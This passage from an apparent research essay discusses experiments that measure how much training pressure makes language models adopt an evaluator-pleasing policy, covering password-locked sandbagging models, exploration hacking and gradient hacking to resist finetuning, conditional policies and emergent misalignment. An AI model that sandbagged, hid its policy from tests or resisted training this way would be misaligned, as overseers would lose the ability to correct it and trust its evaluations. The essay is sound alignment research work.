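Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the model without training it. They can ask it to answer as a seventh grader would, or write the beginning of its reply and let it continue. For example, they could begin with (x + 3)² = x² + 9 and see whether the model expands (x + 5)² as x² + 25. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that writing the beginning of the reply partly recovers the hidden ability of a password-locked model.

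Failing the check does not prove inability either. When Greenblatt and colleagues finetuned locked models on a weaker model's answers, the locked models ended up more accurate than the weaker model, probably because its errors were too hard to imitate fully. A seventh grader's errors may also be too hard to imitate. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025) lists other mundane reasons why finetuning can fail, such as too few examples or demonstrations that follow a human method poorly suited to the model.

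The demonstrations also need to cover the same kind of problem as the main experiment. Training Oak on a reasoning puzzle raised its score on such puzzles by 7 points but did not improve its score on the cybersecurity puzzles.

### Answers that the model never samples

Demonstrations can train the model on any answer the evaluator chooses, but reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model itself produces. If all the answers it samples for a prompt get the same score, those scores provide no training signal in a common form of reinforcement learning.

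Suppose the model gives the rewarded kind of answer with probability 0.00001. A training run that samples 100,000 answers has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99999^100,000) of including at least one. In the other 37% of runs, the reward is never given, so making it ten times larger would change nothing. Researchers who kept raising the reward in such a run would never reach a break-even point, even if a few examples would have been enough to teach the model the policy.

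*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one such run, in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because every attempt failed. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the problem with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had to find a path through a graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model never found the path, so it never earned a reward. None of the four training methods they tried worked, including one meant to make the answers more varied and two meant to give credit for individual steps. When they mixed in an equal number of smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, the model eventually learned to solve the large ones too, with the same algorithm and the same reward for a correct path.

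Other easy graphs did not help. With two-branch graphs in the mix, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. With branches of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. In both cases the training reward leveled off near 0.5 because the model was solving the easy half of the data. A similar failure in the seventh-grade experiment could be just as easy to miss, since the model would still earn rewards for correct answers to easy problems, so researchers should record the reward for errors separately.

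Researchers can also measure the sampling rate before training. If none of 300,000 sampled answers to hard problems matches the evaluator's answer, the true average rate is probably below 0.00001. This takes less compute when the model answers immediately, because researchers can read the probability of the evaluator's answer from the model's output. If the model reasons first, the probability depends on the reasoning, so they usually have to sample.

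Another approach is to seed the behavior by finetuning on a few examples of the evaluator's answers before applying the reward. Hubinger recommends this when researchers can write such examples, and *Physics of RL* proposes it for experiments on reward-seeking. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) shows that a little early exposure can matter a lot in small models, using arithmetic problems set in two kinds of story. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to extend the models' skills to it. At 1% it succeeded, even on the hardest problems, although the pretraining examples of that kind were all very simple.

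If a seeded model learns the evaluator-pleasing policy under a reward that had no effect before, the earlier failure was probably due to sampling. But the seeds also push the model toward that policy, and their effect may not be small, since one demonstration was often enough to unlock a password-locked model. Researchers would need to compare these results with seeded runs that lack the reward for errors. If the models in those runs stay honest, the reward made the difference; otherwise, the seeds alone were enough to change the outcome.

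A low sampling rate is also partly the bias that researchers want to measure. The replicator equation implies that a rare policy spreads slowly even when it earns more reward. Because this slow spread is a real tendency of the learner, removing it by seeding would understate the odds in favor of honesty.

But whether the first example appears depends on how long training runs. At a rate of one in 100,000, a run of 10,000 answers has about a 10% chance of including one, while a run of 10 million will include about 100. A model that stays honest only because the evaluator's answers never came up may stop being honest when its developer trains it for longer. Supervised finetuning on mistaken labels could have the same effect, because the labels supply those answers even if the model would never have produced them. The sampling rate should count toward the measured bias only if the developer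 will use the same method and a similar number of samples.

### Pressure that is too weak, too noisy or too brief

Even if the model samples the evaluator's answers, training may stop before the reward has much effect. In the earlier example, odds of 9,999 to 1 took about 921 steps to become even. If that run had stopped at 500 steps, the odds would still be 67 to 1, and the model would look honest.

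Progress can also be much less steady than this. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave a 4-billion-parameter model a family of programming puzzles that it had never solved in 128 attempts each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions produced no improvement. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, which helped for about 100 steps before progress stalled. After this warm-up, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. If they had skipped the warm-up, or stopped 400 steps after it, they could have concluded that the model was unable to learn the task.

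*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that such plateaus can occur in a simplified model of training on easy and hard tasks together. Until the model can solve the hard tasks, most of its rewards on them come from lucky guesses, which teach it little. Meanwhile, training on the easy tasks keeps improving skills that the hard tasks require.

A plateau can precede a change of policy as well as a gain in ability. In one of Geodesic's simulations, a faithful way of doing a task earned an average reward of 0.8, and cheating earned 1. When cheating was rare at first, the learner adopted the faithful solution, then switched to cheating after enough further training. If the experiment had ended before the switch, the learner would have appeared unable to learn the better-rewarded policy.

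The outcome may also depend on the random seed. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares two reinforcement learning runs from the same early checkpoint. The model improved substantially on school math problems with one seed but barely improved with the other, where it earned reward on validation problems only for using the right format. This difference was not visible in the training reward, so researchers need several runs and a separate test.

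Noise in the grading weakens the pressure further. If graders reward only 30% of the errors a seventh grader would miss and mistakenly reward 20% of correct answers, such an error earns on average only 0.1 more reward than a correct answer. A program that checks for a fixed list of misconceptions avoids this problem, but human graders looking for "subtle errors" may not.

Increasing the pressure doesn't always help. When Prakash and Buvanesh used a weak KL penalty with the method meant to vary the answers, the model began repeating the same characters. A penalty that started strong and then weakened kept training stable, but the model still learned nothing. The choice of algorithm matters too. Greenblatt and colleagues struggled to get PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to work on their password-locked models, although simpler methods recovered most of the hidden ability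 on some tasks.

One control is to use the same setup to teach a harmless habit that the model is unlikely to resist, such as ending an answer with a particular phrase. The model should already sample the phrase about as often as the evaluator's mistakes. If the reward teaches the phrase but not the mistakes, a weak reward or a bad learning rate is less likely to explain the failure. But a fixed phrase is probably easier to learn than a whole set of misconceptions, so a setting that works for the phrase may still be too weak for the mistakes. A closer control is the prompt wording in the design above that produces evaluator-pleasing answers in about 5% of runs without pressure. If the reward doesn't raise that share either, the training setup is probably at fault.

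### Learning that the test does not detect

The model is rewarded for errors that are hard to see, so it might learn the policy without the researchers noticing. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* acknowledges a version of this problem. Tests for deceptive models at the time relied almost entirely on behavior, which a deceptive model would change to pass them.

Taylor and colleagues tested how well people can find hidden underperformance. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify which ones. The second team was not allowed to train the models, and after 160 person-hours it had classified only one of the five correctly. It found nothing suspicious in the answers of Cedar, an underperforming model that had learned to imitate a weaker one.

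The evaluator-pleasing policy also imitates a weaker problem solver. However, researchers in the seventh-grade experiment know both the correct answer and the evaluator's answer to every test problem, so they would easily spot a model that always gave the evaluator's answer, though they could miss one that did so occasionally. Suppose an honest model gets 3% of 200 hard problems wrong, while another model makes the same mistakes and also gives the evaluator's wrong answer on a further 3%. The first makes about 6 errors and the second about 12, so both would count as honest under a threshold of 80% correct.

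The two models are easier to tell apart by the kinds of errors they make than by the number. If one in ten honest mistakes happens to match the evaluator's answer, the honest model will have about one match and the other model about seven. Scaling up the change that finetuning made to the model may also help, as it did with the models that gave bad medical advice.

Another check is whether the reward for errors rose during training. If it did, but the model answers the test problems correctly, the model has learned something that the test doesn't elicit. For example, it might make the errors only when the prompt mentions a seventh grader. Because small changes in a prompt can matter so much, the test should include the original training wording as well as paraphrases.

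Taylor and colleagues also tried simple classifiers meant to detect deception from a model's internal activations. Cedar's scores were clearly raised on many tasks, but harmless habits such as double negatives triggered the classifiers in other models, and the team did not rely on them. Without an answer key, researchers would have to depend much more on such indirect signs.

### A model that avoids being changed

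A model that understood its training might deliberately never give the answers that would earn the reward, so that reinforcement learning couldn't change it. Hubinger calls this exploration hacking. To the researchers, it would look the same as if the model just happened to sample the policy rarely.

*Model Organisms of Misalignment* gives reasons to think that resisting the finetuning would be hard for a model. It would have to skew its own samples to steer the updates they cause. Hubinger and colleagues also expected models that are bad at deception to appear before models that are good at it. They suggested running the same experiments on successive checkpoints from a single pretraining run. If a reward taught the policy to every checkpoint except the most capable ones, that would be a reason to suspect resistance, though a real change in inductive bias could produce the same pattern.

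Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that researchers can train models to resist reinforcement learning, and that current frontier models sometimes reason about resisting it if they know enough about their training.

Supervised finetuning is harder for a model to resist because the researchers choose the answers. Hubinger argues that to resist it, a model would have to predict how changes to its own weights would affect its thinking, and then arrange its thinking so that the training fails. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* adds an argument from research on tamper resistance, which tries to make a model's safety training hard to remove. One method optimizes the weights directly, yet several hundred steps of further finetuning consistently undo it. A model can influence only its own outputs and internal activations, so resisting finetuning should be even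 harder for it than for the method's developers. Better methods of tamper resistance would weaken this argument, and it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning.

Researchers can therefore apply the pressure both ways, once by rewarding the evaluator's answers and once by using them as labels. If a few labels teach the policy but no amount of reward does, the model probably samples those answers too rarely, either by chance or because it is resisting. Seeding would probably work in either case in the seventh-grade experiment, where researchers can write out the evaluator's answer to any problem. But on tasks that people cannot demonstrate, seeding has to rely on easier examples. Hubinger points out that a model that can distinguish the two kinds of task could cooperate on the easier ones and still hold back on the rest.

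## What it shows when the model does learn the disfavored policy

When a reward for errors works, the model starts giving answers like x² + 9. The size of the reward is one reason for caution. Another is that pleasing the evaluator is only one of several policies that give the evaluator's answers to the rewarded questions.

### A narrower policy that earns the same reward

If all the rewarded mistakes are in algebra, a model could repeat the evaluator's algebra mistakes and answer everything else correctly. This conditional policy earns the same reward as the evaluator-pleasing policy, which would also repeat the evaluator's mistakes about geometry or history.

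Barzdukas and colleagues showed how such a tie can turn out, using a model they trained on three conditional policies. Every question was labeled with a year from 2024 to 2027. The policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones, and they made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the finetuning examples. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labeled 2025. The 2025 and 2026 policies earn the same reward on these questions, but the 2025 policy had the larger starting share, and the model went on to use it 81% of the time. Rewarding answers to 2026 questions then moved the model to the 2026 policy. The model never answered a question labeled 2027, although those questions were no harder. The experiment shows that a model can succeed on rewarded questions and fail completely on others. It doesn't show how often this happens, because none of the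 built-in policies answered 2027 questions.

In ordinary models, the inductive bias sometimes favors the broader policy, as when finetuning on bad medical advice led to bad behavior on other subjects. When this will happen is hard to predict. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a survey failed to predict that narrow finetuning would have such broad effects.

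Reinforcement learning may favor narrower policies than finetuning on demonstrations does. In 2026, one team used reinforcement learning to train two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. Both learned to cheat, and they also cheated more often on some new tasks. On other new tasks they tried one trick and stopped, and broader tests found essentially no misbehavior. The team's best guess was that the models had learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive to get reward. When the team instead finetuned the models on demonstrations, both became broadly misaligned. Rewarding a model for giving the evaluator's answers might therefore produce a different policy than finetuning it on those answers, even if both methods teach the same algebra mistakes.

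### How a conditional policy shifts the break-even point

To see how this affects the measurement, suppose that without pressure 0.01% of runs learn the evaluator-pleasing policy, 1% learn the conditional policy and the rest learn the honest policy. Each rewarded algebra mistake favors the first two policies equally over the honest policy. If training follows Bayes' rule, the shares change as follows.

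| Pressure (nats) | Honest | Conditional | Evaluator-pleasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 4.6 | 49.6% | 49.9% | 0.5% |
| 9.2 | 1% | 98% | 1% |

Researchers who test only on algebra will count both kinds of dishonest run as evaluator-pleasing. They will find break-even at 4.6 nats and infer that 1% of runs would please the evaluator without pressure, a hundred times the true share.

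If they test only on other subjects, they will make the opposite mistake and count the conditional runs as honest. The conditional policy stays a hundred times more common than the evaluator-pleasing one at every pressure, so they will never see more than about 1% of runs fail. They might conclude that no reward can overcome the model's honesty.

Something close to this happened in experiments by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026). *Conditional misalignment* finetuned GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful conversations and computer code with hidden security flaws. Asked general questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when flawed code made up 90% of the data. Adding an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the flawed examples, raised the rate to 22% for models trained on 20% flawed code and 25%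 for those trained on 90%. The apparent effect of pressure can therefore depend heavily on the test, although these figures are shares of answers, not of runs.

Researchers have disagreed about whether mixing in harmless data prevents this kind of misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement to the evaluation, because making the test prompts longer, a seemingly neutral choice, substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment.

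Testing on both kinds of question lets researchers classify the runs correctly, but it doesn't make the evaluator-pleasing policy easier to measure. At 9.2 nats, where that policy and honesty are equally likely, each appears in only about 1% of runs. Researchers would need about 3,000 runs to see 30 examples of each, so the method would lose much of its advantage over counting.

A more efficient approach is to measure the odds in two steps. Researchers would first find the pressure at which the honest and conditional policies are equally common, which is 4.6 nats here. They would then keep the algebra pressure high enough that honest runs are rare, and add examples that reward the evaluator's mistakes in other subjects. These examples fit the evaluator-pleasing policy but not the conditional one, and another 4.6 nats of them would make the two policies equally common. The sum, 9.2 nats, is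 the log odds of honesty over pleasing the evaluator. However, a model might respond to geometry examples by learning to repeat the evaluator's mistakes only in algebra and geometry, so the researchers would have to keep some subjects out of training.

### Questions that tell the policies apart

The policies make different predictions about questions unlike those with the reward:

| Test question | Honest | Evaluator-pleasing | Conditional on algebra |
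|---|---|---|---|
| New algebra problem, marked by a seventh grader | Correct | Seventh grader's mistake | Seventh grader's mistake |
| Geometry problem, marked by a seventh grader | Correct | Seventh grader's mistake | Correct |
| History question about a common myth, marked by someone who believes it | Correct | The myth | Correct |
| Algebra problem, marked by a mathematics professor | Correct | Correct | Seventh grader's mistake |

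The ability check has to cover every subject in these tests.

Conditional policies can also depend on the prompt's wording instead of its subject, and research on inoculation prompting shows how this can easily make an experiment's results misleading. In inoculation prompting, the training answers contain an unwanted behavior, and developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for it. They leave the instruction out when people use the model. Because the instruction already explains the behavior, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it as a general habit.

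A team that repeated seven such experiments found that part of the apparent benefit came just from changing the prompt between training and testing. In one experiment, the training answers were playful and in French, and the team wanted to keep only the French. A fixed instruction to be playful suppressed both traits, but using thousands of rewordings of the instruction restored most of the French. In most of the experiments, fixed sentences unrelated to the traits also suppressed some of them, though in one experiment they had the opposite effect. Each result comes from a single random seed, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

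The seventh-grade experiment has the same weakness if every training prompt contains the same sentence about who is marking the work.

The test with the professor can also mislead, because a prompt may trigger a behavior by resembling the training prompt, even when it means the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that match Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, the trained models almost never said they were Hitler, but they often did when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A model might likewise make mistakes for the professor just because "a professor is marking this" resembles "a seventh grader is marking this". Researchers could check for this with one prompt that describes the professor in quite different words and another that doesn't mention marking.

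### False answers without general dishonesty

In 2026, two researchers trained a model on its own plausible but false reasoning to test whether a model that gives false answers becomes dishonest more generally.

The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized language model, 400 blog posts by writers whose gender was on record. They asked it to reason from the evidence in each post and commit to one answer, male or female, and it was wrong 29% of the time. They then made two pairs of true and false training sets from these transcripts. In the first pair, the true set contained the transcripts with right answers and the false set contained those with wrong answers. The second pair used only the 284 transcripts with right answers, and its false set reversed the final answer but left the reasoning unchanged.

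The main test of dishonesty was a set of 90 questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Another model judged how far the answers adopted the Communist Party's framing and how far they avoided the question. Training on false answers gave the same results as training on true ones on both measures. The training reduced the party framing by about 14 percentage points, whatever the labels. Without the true versions for comparison, the researchers might have concluded that training on falsehoods makes a model more honest. Results were similar for Gemma 3 27B.

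The model may not have known its answers were false, in which case it had only learned some wrong facts. To test this, the researchers collected 34 answers that argued persuasively for the wrong gender. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the author's gender from the model's internal activations just before it began to reason. The probe identified the true gender in 74% of these cases, so the model often encoded the right answer before arguing for the wrong one. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 57% to 85%. The probe also can't show that the model used this information.

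These persuasive falsehoods were the only training set that increased the party framing. The effect was small and did not extend to a test of whether models lie under pressure. Telling the model during training that it was playing a deceiver had no consistent effect.

The results suggest that a model can learn to give false answers to one kind of question without learning a general policy of dishonesty. Similarly, if a model in the seventh-grade experiment learned to answer (x + 3)² with x² + 9, its algebra mistakes alone would not show that it was trying to please anyone. The experiment also needs runs that train the model on the same hard problems with correct answers, so that researchers can subtract the effects of the training itself.

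### When false answers do affect other behavior

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found that training on false answers had much broader effects. They finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. When trained on the mathematics answers, the model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions at the lowest level and over 60% at the highest, although nothing in the data was harmful. After training, the model stated wrong answers but still gave the true ones higher probability when choosing from a list.

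Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the conflict between what the model says and what it still represents as true causes the misalignment. The five levels alone are not strong evidence for this, because they also differ in style. One of the milder trivia answers puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while an extreme one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico, and a model might learn from the extreme one to be deliberately absurd.

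A better test used two sets of training answers about the same false facts. The researchers generated one set by instructing a model to assert a false fact, and the other by describing to the model a world in which the fact was true. They removed both prompts before finetuning. Models trained on the second set came to more fully represent the false fact as true, and were less misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts. The wording of the two sets still differed, but neither contained visibly more harmful material.

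This may also explain why the blog posts had so little effect. A model that guesses an author's gender wrongly 29% of the time can't be very sure of the right answer, whereas it can be nearly certain about simple arithmetic. A seventh grader's mistakes are probably somewhere in between. They look like natural slips, but a model that is good at algebra will be confident that they are wrong. Training on them could therefore produce a generally misaligned model rather than an honest or evaluator-pleasing one. If the effect grows with the model's confidence, this outcome may be more common in models that are better at mathematics.

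### The spoonfeeding objection

The critic objected that experiments like the seventh grader's reveal a model's abilities and the gaps in its training set, but little about what it "wants". This is largely right for a single experiment with a large reward, since almost any learner might learn the disfavored policy under that much pressure.

The proposer's reply depends on varying the reward. Suppose one learner switches to the evaluator-pleasing policy at 3 nats and another at 9 nats. Both learners are able to follow the policy and both training sets allow it, so neither fact explains the difference. If the other conditions hold, the first learner is more likely to adopt the policy when nobody rewards it. A developer can use this ranking without deciding whether either learner wants anything.

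The reply works only for policies that researchers can define by behavior and test for. The critic was most concerned about models that try to take over, and the reward needed to teach algebra mistakes doesn't measure that tendency. The blog-post experiment supports the critic on this point, since training on false answers about one subject produced little dishonesty on others. *Knowingly Wrong* shows that such training sometimes does make a model dishonest on other subjects, but the broader misbehavior is an effect of the training, not evidence that the model was inclined to it beforehand.

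Comparisons between setups are more reliable than absolute probabilities. Suppose one training setup breaks even at 60 mislabeled examples and another at 180. If each example is worth 0.05 nats in both, the prior odds in favor of honesty are about 20 to 1 in the first and 8,100 to 1 in the second. If each is worth 0.025 nats, the odds are only 4.5 to 1 and 90 to 1, but the second setup is still safer. The ranking could reverse if examples are worth less in the second setup than in the first. At 0.05 nats per example in the first and 0.015 in the second, the break-even pressures are 3 and 2.7 nats. Researchers therefore have to estimate the slope, in nats per example, for both setups even if they only want to rank them.

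The ranking is also more convincing if it doesn't depend on how researchers apply the pressure. An evaluator-pleasing model trained with a reward for errors is one that researchers deliberately train to have the property they want to study. *Three types of model organism* recommends building such models in several independent ways and trusting the behaviors that appear in all of them. Here, researchers could separately apply pressure through rewards, mistaken labels and different prompts. If the same setup needs the least pressure to learn the disfavored policy under all three, that result is probably not a quirk of one method.

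Strong pressure may also damage a model in ways that look like a change of policy. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested models that other researchers had trained to have particular faults or personalities. Most had less consistent preferences than the models they started from, and many followed instructions less well. One model trained to defer to users used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. Some also brought up a fictional AI system from their training documents in unrelated conversations.

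Readers disputed how much of this was damage. One of the developers explained that they had trained the models without reasoning, which probably accounts for the broken format. Another reader pointed out that we should expect a model trained to be poetic or flattering to follow some instructions less precisely. In the seventh-grade experiment, researchers can at least check whether a model still solves unrelated problems, and compare it with models given the same amount of training on correct answers.

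### Extrapolating to zero pressure

Estimating absolute probabilities requires extending the fitted line from the tested pressures down to zero, and the objection to spoonfeeding is strongest at this step. Even if the line fits well at every tested pressure, something too rare to notice at those pressures may matter more at zero.

Suppose the log odds follow the line exactly, with 0.01% of runs pleasing the evaluator at zero pressure, but in a further 0.1% of runs an unlucky sequence of early examples leads to the same policy whatever the pressure. At 7 nats, these extra runs raise the share that please the evaluator from 9.9% to 10.0%, too small a change to detect with 50 runs. At zero pressure, they raise it from 0.01% to 0.11%, so the line underestimates the risk by a factor of 11. It would take about 2,700 runs without pressure to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that pleases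 the evaluator. A fitted line therefore can't replace doing as many runs without pressure as is practical.

Testing lower pressures can catch other problems. If the line is right, about 1.5% of runs at 5 nats, or 6 in 400, should produce a model that pleases the evaluator. If none did, that would suggest a threshold below which the pressure has little effect, and the line would overestimate the risk at zero pressure.

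The relationship can change direction. In the experiments with flawed code, when the prompt asked for a Python string, the overall rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of flawed code. On some questions, however, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Extrapolating from the falling part would predict more misalignment with less flawed code. An average across questions can hide such reversals, so researchers should plot the results for each kind of question before choosing a formula.

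### Extrapolating to more capable models

The proposer was worried about models more capable than those on which researchers can do hundreds of runs. The critic agreed that consistent bad behavior in weak models would be a reason to worry about future models, but thought the evidence would not be very strong, partly because of the gap in ability and partly because what people write online about AI takeover may influence weaker models more.

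One way to bridge the gap is to measure a series of models and look for a trend. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) did this for harmful finetuning data, using 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each finetuning set had 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful. Larger models generally learned the harmful behavior from less exposure. One of the eight model families, Gemma 2, probably showed the opposite trend, so even the direction of the trend may differ between families.

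A lower break-even count in larger models also wouldn't necessarily mean a weaker bias. Suppose two models both have prior odds of 9,999 to 1 in favor of honesty. If each example shifts the log odds by 0.05 nats in the smaller model and 0.1 nats in the larger one, they will break even at about 184 and 92 examples, because the larger model learns more from each example. Bowen and colleagues measured how much harmful behavior the models learned. That measurement can't distinguish a weaker bias from faster learning, but estimating the slope for each model could.

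Even a trend measured in nats leaves a wide range of predictions. Suppose the break-even pressure is 12 nats for a model with 1 billion parameters and falls by 1 nat each time the size doubles. After ten doublings, at about a trillion parameters, the break-even pressure would be 2 nats, and 12% of runs would please the evaluator without any reward for it. If the pressure fell by 0.8 nats per doubling instead, it would be 4 nats at that size, and only 1.8% of runs would do so. Researchers would need very precise measurements on the smaller models to tell these two trends apart.

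The trend may also break when models gain a new ability. Results from models that can't predict a seventh grader's mistakes don't show what bias the first model that can will have. More capable models may also be better at recognizing which questions resemble their training. Barzdukas and colleagues expect models to notice the differences between training tasks and real use more easily as they improve. If so, conditional policies may become more common, and tests will have to use questions less like the rewarded ones to find them.
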